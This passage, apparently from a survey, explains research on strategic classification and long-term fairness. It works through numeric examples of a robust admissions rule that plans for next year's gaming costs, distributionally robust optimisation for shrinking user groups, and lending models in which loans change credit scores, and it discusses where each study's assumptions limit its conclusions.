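Suppose a university is choosing between two rules. If it used rule X this year, it would misjudge 2 applicants in 100. Next year, using the best rule then available, it would misjudge between 3 and 10 in 100, depending on how costs change. If it used rule Y this year, it would misjudge 4 in 100, and between 2 and 5 next year with the best rule then available. The university would choose X if it looked only at this year, but Y if it planned for the worst case over both years, because the worst-case total is 9 with Y and 12 with X.

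Alhanouti and colleagues write this choice as a min-max-min problem:

min over w of { R₀(w) + max over ω in Ω(w) of [ min over w' of R_ω(w') ] }

R₀ and R_ω are the average strategic hinge loss under the first-stage and second-stage costs, and Ω(w) is the uncertainty set. The innermost step finds the best second rule for given costs. The middle step finds the costs under which the best second rule has the highest loss, and the outermost step picks the first rule with the lowest total loss.

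The middle step searches for the costs that are worst for the university, so the plan protects the university from costs that would lead it to make errors, but not applicants from costs they can't afford. The university can add linear restrictions on either rule. For instance, it could limit the weight on extracurriculars if families start spending heavily on them.

### How approximation makes the problem solvable

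The problem is hard to solve because the unknown costs affect the loss through the dual norm, the most that one unit of effort can add to an applicant's total. Alhanouti and colleagues replace the dual norm with a simpler upper bound, the product of a constant, the easiest available change and the largest weight. For weights of 0.85 and 0.15 and the first-stage costs, the dual norm is 0.99, while the upper bound is 1.39 with the constant they give for straight-line distance.

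Alhanouti and colleagues regard this overestimate as an advantage, because it makes the rule more cautious about unqualified people who game it. But the training loss also overestimates the rise that qualified people can achieve, so it underestimates how many of them a strict rule would shut out. They accept this on the grounds that admitting unqualified people is usually a worse error than misjudging qualified ones.

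The simpler formula still multiplies two unknowns, the ease of change and the largest weight. A standard technique, the McCormick envelope, replaces their product with a new variable that has linear upper and lower bounds. Suppose the largest weight is between 0 and 1 and the ease of change is between 0 and 0.5. At a weight of 0.5 and an ease of 0.25, the true product is 0.125, but the envelope allows any value from 0 to 0.25.

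Every part of the problem is now linear, so an algorithm can solve it by gradually adding worst cases. The algorithm proposes a first rule, finds the second-stage costs that hurt the university most under that rule, adds them to the list of cases the next proposal must handle, and repeats. It stops when the best total it has found equals the lowest total still possible.

Finding the approximate solution takes about 12 seconds with two features and about two minutes with 60. An exhaustive search of the original problem takes almost five hours even with two features. However, the approximate solution's total loss was on average 24.5% above the true minimum, and the gap ranged from 8% to 44% depending on the limits chosen for the envelope. Tighter limits didn't reliably narrow the gap. Using the exact formula in the first stage cut the average gap to 10.75% and added only about three seconds.

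### The admissions experiment

Alhanouti and colleagues simulated 10,000 applicants using national figures on SAT scores and extracurricular activities in 2018 and 2019. An applicant counted as qualified if 0.85 times her standardised SAT score plus 0.15 times her standardised number of activities exceeded a cutoff based on an SAT score of 1210 and four or five activities. The weights came from a survey of how important colleges consider each factor. Random errors in the qualification labels made borderline cases harder to judge.

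The researchers compared their forward-looking rule with a baseline rule that accounts for gaming this year but not for its own effect on next year's costs. They ran 25 trials, each with 100 test applicants, and averaged the second-stage results over 10 draws from the uncertainty set.

| Per 100 applicants in each stage | Forward-looking rule | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first stage | 26.80 | 25.92 |
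| Errors, second stage | 7.43 | 23.74 |
| **Errors, total** | **34.23** | **49.66** |
| Unqualified people who game, first stage | 13.44 | 24.64 |
| Unqualified people who game, second stage | 2.30 | 16.46 |
| **Unqualified people who game, total** | **15.74** | **41.10** |
| Qualified people who adapt, first stage | 23.52 | 9.12 |
| Qualified people who adapt, second stage | 0.18 | 1.84 |
| **Qualified people who adapt, total** | **23.70** | **10.96** |

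The forward-looking rule made slightly more errors in the first stage and far fewer in the second. Its uncertainty set was smaller, and every ω in it was below 1, so gaming was harder in the second stage than in the first. The same pattern appeared with ten features, in a fully artificial population, and when changing one feature affected how hard it was to change another. The increase in first-stage errors can be larger, however. With ten features, they rose from 26.40 to 38.30 per 100, and the people misjudged in the first stage were not the ones who benefited in the second.

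### When next year's costs matter to the institution

The second-stage gain is surprisingly large, given that the university learns the new costs before it sets its second rule. If everyone faces the same costs and the university can move its threshold freely, it can cancel the effect of gaming, as the bank did with group A. Its errors are then the same whatever the costs are, so nothing it did the year before affects its accuracy.

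If the cost of a point changed, the bank would adjust its threshold for group A as follows:

| Cost of a point next year | Points people can add | Accurate threshold | Errors | Burden on qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 85 | 0% | 0.3125 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 80 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 70 | 0% | 0.125 |

In this case, costs that depend on the bank's earlier rule affect only its applicants. The rule that Alhanouti and colleagues define accepts anyone whose weighted total is at least zero, with no separate constant that would let the university raise its threshold. The university can therefore respond to easier gaming only by changing the weights, so costs affect accuracy. This restriction may explain much of the large second-stage gain.

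An institution might also be unable to cancel the effect of gaming because it learns the new costs too late, a law fixes its threshold, or groups face different costs. When members of group A can add 20 points and members of group B can add 10, the bank misjudges at least 5% of applicants. If the cost of a point doubled for both groups, they could add 10 and 5, and the minimum error rate would fall to 2.5%. If it doubled only for group B, they could add 20 and 5, and the minimum would rise to 7.5%. So the argument for planning ahead is strongest when costs are unequal, but in the admissions experiment everyone faces the same costs.

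### Whether qualified people benefit

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Alhanouti and colleagues write that their method can benefit qualified candidates as well as the algorithm. The table about group A shows how that could happen. When points become harder to gain, a bank can lower its threshold without letting in anyone unqualified, which reduces the burden on qualified people. If the bank instead keeps its threshold at 80 when points cost 0.10, the burden on group A doubles to 0.50, and the bank turns away qualified people who start between 60 and 69.

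The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, because Alhanouti and colleagues counted how many people adapted but did not report social burden. A qualified person may do nothing because the rule already accepts her, which lowers the burden, or because acceptance costs more than it is worth to her, which raises it.

The published figures limit how many qualified people the forward-looking rule can have turned away in the second stage. In the model, people game the rule only if it gets them accepted, so each unqualified person who games it accounts for one error. Subtracting these from the rule's second-stage errors leaves 5.13 per 100 applicants, so at most that many were qualified people turned away. At least 23.52 per 100 were qualified, since that many qualified people adapted in the first stage. Most qualified people must therefore have been accepted in the second stage without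 adapting. How much acceptance would have cost the others is unknown, and each point had become more costly for them to gain.

The forward-looking rule very probably placed a heavier burden on qualified people in the first stage than the baseline did. Costs were the same under both rules, but 23.52 qualified people per 100 applicants had to adapt under the forward-looking rule, compared with 9.12 under the baseline. By the same subtraction, up to 13.36 errors per 100 applicants could be qualified people turned away by the forward-looking rule, compared with at most 1.28 under the baseline. Some of the 13.36 may instead be unqualified people whom the rule accepted without their adapting.

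The other four tests are inconclusive. Across both stages, the number of qualified people who adapted was higher under the forward-looking rule in two of them and lower in the other two. None of the tests divided applicants into groups, so they provide no evidence about the social gap, which Milli and colleagues proved can widen as a rule becomes more robust. An institution that cared about the burden could add it to the loss in both stages, much as Levanon and Rosenfeld do for a single round.

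### Which way costs move

The model's advice depends heavily on two assumptions. One is about whether putting more weight on a feature raises or lowers the cost of changing it. In the example of colleges that stopped requiring test scores, test preparation became cheaper as demand fell, which implies that more weight makes a feature more expensive to change.

The main experiment assumes the opposite. All the numbers in G are positive, so a heavier weight on SAT scores allows a higher ω and makes the scores easier to raise. Alhanouti and colleagues explain that students shift their time and money towards whatever the university emphasises, and that preparing for the SAT is relatively cheap. Both effects could be real, since a sudden rise in demand may push up tutors' prices at first and later attract more tutors and cheaper courses. But a university has to know which effect will dominate next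 year, because that determines whether it should put more or less weight on a feature to discourage gaming.

Alhanouti and colleagues also ran a test with negative numbers in G, so that a heavier weight made gaming harder. The forward-looking rule again made fewer errors, 40.44 in total against 67.11, so the method can work in either direction. In each test, however, the researchers drew the real costs from the same set of inequalities that the university had used to plan. They did not test a university that plans for costs to move in one direction when they move in the other. They suggest setting the numbers in F, h and G from expert judgement or from data on how applicants responded to past policies.

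### Rescaling the weights

The model's other questionable assumption is that the absolute size of the weights matters. If a university divides all its weights by ten, the new rule accepts the same people, because dividing a total by ten doesn't change whether it is at least zero. Applicants also have no reason to respond differently. But the uncertainty set changes. The largest possible ω for SAT scores falls from 2.12 with weights of 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.71 with weights of 0.085 and 0.015. In the model, next year's applicants can then move their scores by at most 0.82 units instead of 2.45.

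Some of the forward-looking rule's advantage could therefore come from using smaller weights, which would not actually make gaming harder. The training loss discourages very small weights because it penalises any total close to zero, but this is a side effect of the loss, and a university would face no such penalty. When G is negative, the university can instead appear to deter gaming by making all its weights larger.

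Fixing the scale, for example by requiring the weights to add up to 1, would remove the problem, and the model already allows linear restrictions of this kind. But Alhanouti and colleagues state that they left the weights unrestricted in the test on an artificial population, where the forward-looking rule's advantage was especially large (30.58 errors compared with 66.72). Repeating the comparison with the scale fixed would show how much of that advantage comes from a change in what the rule rewards.

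### Adding demographic parity

A 2026 workshop paper, *Fair Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, adds groups to the model and requires demographic parity. It reports trade-offs between robustness and fairness across the two stages and between groups. It also reports an "asymmetric robustness" that preserves "stronger protections from disadvantaged groups".

That last phrase has two possible meanings. If "from" is a mistake for "for", the rule protects disadvantaged applicants better than others. Read literally, the phrase means that the rule protects the university more against gaming by disadvantaged applicants than against gaming by others, which could increase the burden on qualified disadvantaged applicants. The published abstract doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, whether the groups face different costs, how large the trade-offs are,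 or whether anyone measured the burden on qualified people.

Estornell and colleagues found fairness reversals, so it also matters whether the university checks parity before or after people respond. After people respond to a threshold of 80, the bank accepts 40% of group A and 30% of group B. If points became twice as hard to gain for both groups and the bank lowered its threshold to 70, it would still accept 40% of group A but 35% of group B. Making gaming harder for everyone can therefore narrow the gap in acceptance rates. If points became harder to gain only for group B, the gap would widen.

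Requiring parity in each year may also not be enough. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reviews research on fairness over time and reports, as a central finding, that imposing fairness in every round can fail to produce fairness over the whole period and can even harm the disadvantaged group.

### Protecting groups that might leave

An older line of research uses "robust" in a different sense. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, where people who get poor results stop using them instead of adapting. The service retrains on data from those who remain, so it becomes less accurate for any group that has shrunk, and more of that group's members leave.

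In their model, the expected size of a group in the next round is:

next size = current size × share who stay + newcomers

As a group's average loss rises, a smaller share of its users stay. Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 new users per round, and the share who leave each round equals the group's error rate. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000.

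A service that starts out fair can drift into this situation. Suppose it must pick one number for two equally large groups, one of which wants −1 and the other 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. The average, 0, treats both groups alike. But if chance raises one group's share to 51%, the average shifts to 0.02 in its favour. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.04, so more of the smaller group leaves. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that when the share who stay falls exponentially with the loss, any such disturbance eventually drives the service away from the fair outcome, and the only other resting points serve one group completely.

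Their remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the worst average loss over many reweightings of the data instead of the ordinary average. The service does not need to know who belongs to which group. It needs only a lower limit, α, on the smallest group's share of users. The limit determines how far the weights may depart from the original data, by a measure called chi-squared divergence:

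largest allowed divergence = (1/α − 1)²

If α is 0.2, the largest allowed divergence is 16, which is wide enough to include the reweighting that counts only members of the smallest group. The worst-case loss is therefore at least that group's average loss. It is an upper limit on every group's average loss, and reducing it lowers that limit. In practice, the method gives no weight to people whose loss is below a threshold and extra weight to those furthest above it. If it keeps the worst-case loss low enough, each group's share stays above α, and the guarantee carries over to the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

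In a simulation with two groups, a model trained the ordinary way usually became much less accurate for the minority after about 300 rounds, while the robust method's accuracy stayed at about 80%. The researchers also tested text-prediction software with 1,000 paid participants, who retyped tweets written in either African-American or standard American English. With the robust method, median satisfaction among those typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly among those typing standard American English. The researchers then used these answers to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink, without observing whether participants kept using the software.

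Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the people with high losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also note that an adversary can create data that look like a badly served minority. This is a particular problem when people game the rule. If the bank sets its threshold at 60, the only people it misclassifies are unqualified people who raised their scores, so the method would give them the most weight. The method also cannot detect a burden that involves no errors, such as group A's at a threshold of 80.

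### Later work on repeated retraining

Later researchers have applied worst-group training beyond user retention. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language-model reasoning, treating problems of different difficulty as the groups. Other researchers have continued to study who remains after many rounds. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that when a minority has the higher loss, a smaller difference in the groups' sizes leads to an equal or smaller difference in their losses. The proof assumes that the data within each group stay the same. If members of a shrinking minority instead adopt the majority's tastes, the difference in losses may narrow, but few would call the reason fair.

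Gaming can cause similar problems even if nobody leaves. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Xie and Zhang found in 2024 that repeatedly retraining a rule on data from people who respond to it can produce lasting disparities, even when the institution enforces fairness in each round.

Lenders also never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a method that plans for the worst case over these unseen outcomes. In the paper's lending simulation, the method can begin by assuming that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying is anywhere from 0 to 1, then narrow the range using data on accepted applicants. After 400 rounds, the average range was about 0.16 to 0.24. A lender that plans for the worst case can therefore become less cautious as evidence accumulates, but only if it is right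 about how much the chance of repaying can differ between similar applicants.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) comes closest to joining the two meanings of "robust". In its setting, an institution has a model of how people will react to each possible rule, but the model may be wrong, for instance because the institution has misjudged their costs. The institution chooses the rule that does best in the worst case among all reactions within a fixed distance of the predicted ones. If the true reactions are within that distance, the rule's real loss cannot exceed the worst case the institution planned for. The same method can protect a minority that reacts differently from the population as a whole, if the difference is small enough. However, the allowed distance is the same for every rule, so the method cannot account for some rules leaving the institution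 less certain about next year's costs than others.

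## The case for accepting more of the disadvantaged group now

An institution that plans for the worst case treats next year's applicants mainly as a risk, even though its decisions this year help determine how qualified those applicants will be. For example, a borrower's record improves if they repay a loan and worsens if they default. Some researchers therefore argue that an institution should accept more of a disadvantaged group now, because the people who succeed will be stronger applicants later. How much the group gains depends on how many of the extra people accepted succeed.

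### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gave this argument the form that much later work has followed. In their model, a borrower's score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults, while an applicant whom the bank rejects keeps the score she had. If p is her chance of repaying, a loan changes her score on average by:

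expected change = p × points gained by repaying − (1 − p) × points lost by defaulting

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying can expect to gain 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points. With a 60% chance, she can expect to lose 15. The expected change is zero when the chance of repaying is 150 ÷ (75 + 150), or two thirds, so a loan raises an applicant's expected score only if her chance is higher than that.

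The bank has a balance point too. If it earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it profits on average only when the chance of repayment exceeds 5 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 83%. Liu, Dean and colleagues assume that the bank always needs better odds than the borrower does, because a default can cost it the whole loan while a repaid loan earns it only interest. The case for wider acceptance is strongest for applicants between the two balance points, here those with a 67% to 83% chance of repaying, because they would gain on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make.

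### When a fairness constraint helps and when it harms

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have an 80% chance, 20 have a 70% chance, 20 have a 60% chance, and 30 have a 40% chance. A bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| People accepted | Lowest chance of repayment accepted | Bank's profit on the group | Change in the group's average score |
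|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 4 | +5.25 |
| 30 | 80% | 0 | +11.25 |
| 50 | 70% | −16 | +12.75 |
| 70 | 60% | −44 | +9.75 |
| 90 | 40% | −96 | −2.25 |

A bank that wants only profit accepts 10 people, but the group would do best if the bank accepted 50. Beyond that, each extra loan does more harm than good on average, and once the bank accepts more than about 86 people, the group is worse off than if nobody had lent to it.

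A fairness constraint moves the bank to a higher acceptance rate in this table, but it doesn't ensure that the rate is the best one for the disadvantaged group. Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the common acceptance rate that costs it least. If the disadvantaged group is small, bad loans to its members cost the bank little, so the common rate ends up close to the one the bank prefers for the larger group. In this example, a common rate of 50% would more than double the smaller group's gain, while a rate of 90% would lower its average score. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. A bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline, under their assumption that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs for their expected score to rise.

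Equality of opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30% of the group are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, while half of the advantaged group have a 90% chance of repaying and half have an 80% chance. If a profit-seeking bank lends only to the certain repayers and those with a 90% chance, it accepts every future repayer in the disadvantaged group but only 53% of those in the advantaged group. Equality of opportunity requires these shares to be equal. If the advantaged group is four times as large, the most profitable way to equalise them is to turn away nearly half of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay.

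Liu, Dean and colleagues find a stronger case for fairness constraints when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Such a bank lends too little, so it can expand lending further before the extra loans do harm. They also suggest that, instead of comparing groups, the bank could maximise the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, a bank willing to give up its whole profit of 4, but no more, would accept 30 people. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans change scores, which the usual fairness constraints do not use.

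### When a fairer rule is better for both sides

The table shows only one round, so wider acceptance appears to help applicants at the bank's expense. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study when a fairer rule would also benefit the bank once applicants return with changed scores.

They start with rules that balance the bank's loss against unfairness to applicants:

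(1 − λ) × bank's loss + λ × unfairness

The *fairness weight*, λ, runs from 0 to 1. On the original data, each weight gives a rule that cannot be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. The researchers then let each rule change people's scores, reapply the rule to the new scores, and compare the results.

They measure unfairness in two ways. *Rawlsian* fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the worse-off group, while *egalitarian* fairness depends on the gap between the groups. If a bank rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other, Rawlsian unfairness is 60 and egalitarian unfairness is 30. Rejecting 60% of both groups would cut the egalitarian figure to zero but leave the Rawlsian one unchanged. Raising the Rawlsian weight therefore never lowers either group's acceptance rate, but raising the egalitarian weight can lower the advantaged group's.

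The argument concerns applicants at the bank's *break-even point*, which is an 83% chance of repayment when a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to one of them today costs the bank nothing on average. Suppose repaying would raise her chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. Counting the profit on a repaid loan as 1, the next loan would then earn the bank an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If she defaults instead, the bank rejects her next time and loses nothing further. Accepting her today is therefore worth 0.83 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the next round. If the bank rejects her today, her chance of repaying stays at 83%, so it can expect no profit from her in the next round.

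The wider rule doesn't reduce her chances of acceptance either. If she repays, the bank accepts her again. If she defaults, it may reject her next time, but under the stricter rule it would have rejected her both times.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the bank less than if it had rejected them. Under Rawlsian fairness, with unfairness measured by rejection rates, there is then a positive weight on fairness such that, for any lower weight, including zero, a fairer rule does at least as well for both sides in the next round and better for at least one. The result for egalitarian fairness needs two more conditions. The bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh any loss from rejecting more of the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must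 not overtake the advantaged group, which would open a gap in the opposite direction.

However, the comparison covers only the round after scores have changed, so it omits the bank's losses on the first loans. These losses are negligible for applicants just below the break-even point and grow as the threshold falls. A first loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has an expected cost to the bank of 0.2. If repaying raised her chance to 90%, the expected gain from the next loan would be 0.32, which more than covers the loss. For an applicant with a 70% chance, the expected cost is 0.8. Even if repaying once made her certain to repay again, the expected gain from the next loan would be only 0.7, so the bank would need a third round to recover its money.

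### What the credit data add

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theorem on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the credit data used in the social burden study. The bank again earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and the researchers varied how much a repayment raised it. The table shows the results under Rawlsian fairness. The second column comes from the same formula as the two-thirds figure.

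| Points gained by repaying | Chance of repayment at which a loan stops lowering the expected score | Fairness weights that a fairer rule beats | Threshold for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 67% | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 50% | below 0.27 | about 550 |

When the bank gave no weight to fairness, its threshold was about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. The threshold for white applicants hardly changed in any of the three cases. The more a repaid loan helps a borrower, the further the bank can lower the threshold for Black applicants before its later losses outweigh its later gains.

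The egalitarian results were much less encouraging. As the fairness weight approached 0.4, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants made up 88% of the population, the bank lost more business with them than it gained by lending to more Black applicants. Its second-round loss was lowest when fairness had no weight. The argument that fairness pays for itself therefore applies to lending more to the worse-off group, but gives little support to raising the threshold for the better-off group.

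In these simulations, a rejection also lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. This is harsh, since Liu, Dean and colleagues note that a refused application affects a real score much less than a default does. But the penalty does not explain the results in the table, because whether a rejected applicant loses 50 points or none, the bank rejects her again in the next round and neither gains nor loses money. A more serious limitation is that the rules use a separate threshold for each group, which the law may forbid.

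### When accuracy improves because people get worse

The bank in these tests counts only the money it makes or loses on loans. Much of the research on strategic classification instead counts mistakes, with a wrongful refusal counted like any other. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an institution that measures its loss by counting mistakes can appear to benefit from a rule that makes people less qualified.

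Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and that repaying leaves this chance unchanged for the next loan while defaulting cuts it to 20%. If the bank rejects her both this year and next, its second decision has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it accepts her now and she repays, next year's decision still has a 50% chance of being wrong, but if she defaults, rejecting her next year has only a 20% chance of being wrong. Accepting her now therefore lowers the bank's expected error rate next year from 50% to 35%, even though no applicant has become more likely to repay and those who defaulted have become less likely to.

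The researchers tested this case on the credit data, with scores that could only fall. As the fairness weight rose, the bank accepted more Black applicants, many of them defaulted, and the group's average chance of repayment declined. A fairer rule was more accurate than the rules with small fairness weights, but when the researchers measured the bank's loss in money, no fairer rule lost less than the one that ignored fairness.

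A measure of fairness can mislead in the same way. Suppose an institution counts only wrongful refusals, and being refused damages people more than being accepted and failing would. Refusing more people can then improve its record, because some of those it turns away become unqualified and no longer count as wrongly refused. To know whether wider acceptance is working, the institution therefore has to track how many people are qualified as well as its errors.

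### When people decide whether to become qualified

In the lending models, people's scores change because of what happens to them. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let people choose instead. Before applying, each person decides whether to pay for the training or study that would make her qualified. She invests if:

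value of acceptance × (share of qualified people accepted − share of unqualified people accepted) > cost of becoming qualified

She judges her prospects by how the institution has treated people like her, so both shares are for her own group. Wider acceptance can therefore weaken her reason to invest. If a rule accepts 90% of the group's qualified members and 20% of its unqualified ones, becoming qualified raises her chance of acceptance by 70 percentage points. Under a more generous rule that accepts 100% and 60%, it raises her chance by only 40 points.

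After people have invested, the institution picks the rule that suits it best, and the next round of people responds to that rule. Liu, Wilson and colleagues show that this process often settles in a state that favours one group. Suppose two groups are the same size and a test score reveals who is qualified, but people in the first group are qualified if they score at least 50, while those in the second need at least 70. The test understates the first group's ability, and the institution must use one threshold for everybody. Acceptance is worth 0.5, the investment needed to become qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the institution loses as much from an unqualified person as it gains from a qualified one.

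| Threshold | Qualified in the first group | Qualified in the second group | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| about 58 | 42% | 42% | Only if nothing disturbs it |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

At a threshold of 70, the institution rejects many qualified people in the first group, so fewer people in that group invest. With so few of them qualified, the institution has no reason to lower the threshold. At 50, it accepts some unqualified people in the second group, so people in that group have less reason to invest. The balanced outcome in the middle is fragile, because any small lead for one group moves the threshold towards the level that suits that group.

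A further argument for acting now is that a temporary intervention can have a lasting effect. If the institution starts at 70 and a regulator makes it use 50 for a single round, half of the first group become qualified, and the institution then prefers to stay at 50 after the regulator withdraws. But the second group's share of qualified people falls from 50% to 36%, so the policy changes which group has the advantage.

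Liu, Wilson and colleagues consider two remedies that need not sacrifice either group. The first is to give each group its own threshold, and thresholds of 50 and 70 would lead half of each group to become qualified. This works whenever a perfect rule exists for each group. Where none does, a group that starts with few qualified members can get stuck there under its own rule, although a shared rule would have given it more reason to invest. The second is to subsidise the cost of becoming qualified. In their model, this raises the share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group whether or not a perfect rule exists, though it can reduce the share in the other group. Hu and colleagues found that subsidies could backfire, but those subsidies paid for changes in features that made nobody more qualified, such as a test-preparation course rather than a better school.

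### Retraining on people who have adapted

Institutions seldom know the best rule and usually refit the old one to recent data. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a college that does this every year. Checking who is qualified takes time, so staff label only a few records by hand. For the rest, the college labels applicants as qualified if last year's rule accepted them. Applicants improve their records to satisfy last year's rule, and in this model the improvement is genuine.

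Suppose that the data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four applicants then improve their records enough for the rule to accept them all, and all four are added to the data as qualified, although only three are. Staff label two more people correctly, one qualified and one not. Seven of the ten people in the data are now labelled qualified, compared with two of the original four, so the next rule is more lenient. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round. If hand-labelled records are scarce enough, the college eventually accepts everybody. In their simulations, the rate climbed towards 100% with one hand-labelled record for every 20 automatic ones.

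The share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall at the same time. As the threshold drops, people who would have worked to reach the old one no longer need to, while others can reach the new one for the first time. If more people start just below the old threshold than just below the new one, fewer people improve. Xie and Zhang propose labeling each record at random, using its estimated chance of being qualified. A record with a 70% chance is then labeled qualified 70% of the time instead of always, which stops the drift.

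They then require the college to meet demographic parity every year. They prove that without this constraint, there are always some populations and costs for which the disadvantaged group overtakes the other in the next round. With it, the group stays behind if people perceive the threshold accurately enough. Parity gives the disadvantaged group less reason to strive by lowering its threshold, and it keeps the other group striving. If the college lifted the constraint, it would again accept fewer members of the disadvantaged group.

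This is a weaker objection to fairness constraints than it may seem. The first half of the result shows only that overtaking is possible, not how often it would happen. While the constraint lasts, the college accepts the two groups at equal rates, and members of the disadvantaged group spend less to get in. The result does undermine the hope that a few years of enforced parity would make the constraint unnecessary.

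Xie and Zhang also suggest retraining the rules for the two groups differently. If the groups are identical but staff underrate one of them, the college could use random labels for the favoured group and let the underrated group's acceptance rate drift upwards. The gap between the groups first shrinks and then reverses, so the college has to stop at the right moment, which was the fifth round in one of their simulations.

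### The price of fairness over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, return to the lending model and ask how much profit a bank gives up to be fair. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up within a chosen distance of each other. The *price of fairness* is the share of the bank's best possible profit that it loses in the worst case:

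price of fairness = 1 − best profit under the fairness limit ÷ best profit without it

In a single round, keeping the groups' average scores equal can cost the bank close to 100% of its profit, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose they have the same average score and differ only in that one contains the bank's few profitable borrowers. Lending to those borrowers would raise their group's average, so a bank that must keep the averages equal and refuses to make loans that harm people has to turn them away.

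Jabbari and Wang find that the cost to the bank can almost vanish over many rounds. The bank follows an *investment policy*, lending to people whose scores it expects to rise, even if it loses money on them at first. Most of these borrowers reach the top of the scale, where they repay reliably and earn the bank its full profit in every later round. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between groups. It also earned more than a policy that maximised each round's profit and two that enforced fairness in every round.

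The theorem behind this result needs very favourable conditions. In its main version, the bank drops anyone who fails once, and people worth investing in must have a tiny chance of failure. If the advantaged group leads by at least 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, that chance can be at most 10% divided by a large constant. With a constant of 10, borrowers may default at most 1% of the time, whereas the default rate is 17% to 33% in the band between the bank's balance point and the borrower's. Each success must also cut the chance of a later failure by at least two thirds.

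A second version drops those conditions and lets the bank observe many loans before it adjusts a score. But it assumes that a loan raises every applicant's expected score, which rules out the harm that Liu, Dean and colleagues warned of. Both versions also add up profits without discounting them, so a gain in the hundredth round counts as much as a loss in the first. The simulation is more reassuring on one point, because the investment policy did well even though repayment improved less steeply than the main theorem requires.

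### Learning about the people an institution rejects

To follow any of these policies, a lender has to know who would repay, but it never learns this about the people it rejects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, another paper by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, shows that a lender that tests for equality of opportunity using only its borrowers will always pass, however many qualified applicants it has turned away. Everyone in the data got a loan, so the measured share of qualified people accepted is 100% in both groups.

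Their remedy is to predict the missing outcomes and allow for errors in the predictions. Suppose the lender wants the true gap between groups, for instance in accuracy, to be at most 5 percentage points. It can ensure this by keeping the gap calculated with predicted outcomes below 2.5 points and the distortion from wrong predictions below 2.5 points as well. The distortion depends on how wrong the predictions are and how many people the lender rejects. The lender can therefore reduce it by accepting more people, especially from groups it knows little about. Each extra loan also provides information, which is a separate reason to accept more people.

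In a simulated lending market, methods that learned only from accepted borrowers left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points in equality of opportunity. The new method reduced the gap to 5 points or less, about as well as a method given everyone's true outcome. But the lender earned 246, compared with 625 under a method that ignored fairness. The new method's guarantee also holds only if the lender has given everyone it might reject some chance of acceptance. Some of the people the lender accepts to learn about them will default, which will lower their scores.

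### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

Nearly all of these results depend on assumed dynamics. Whether wider lending helps a group depends on how far a default lowers a score compared with how far a repaid loan raises it. The researchers choose those numbers, and moderate changes to them reverse the advice. If repaying added 37.5 points instead of 75, an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would lose about 9 points on average from a loan instead of gaining about 19. Liu, Dean and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a fairness constraint requires a careful model of such outcomes. They study only one round, partly because they expect economic conditions to matter more than lending decisions over longer periods.

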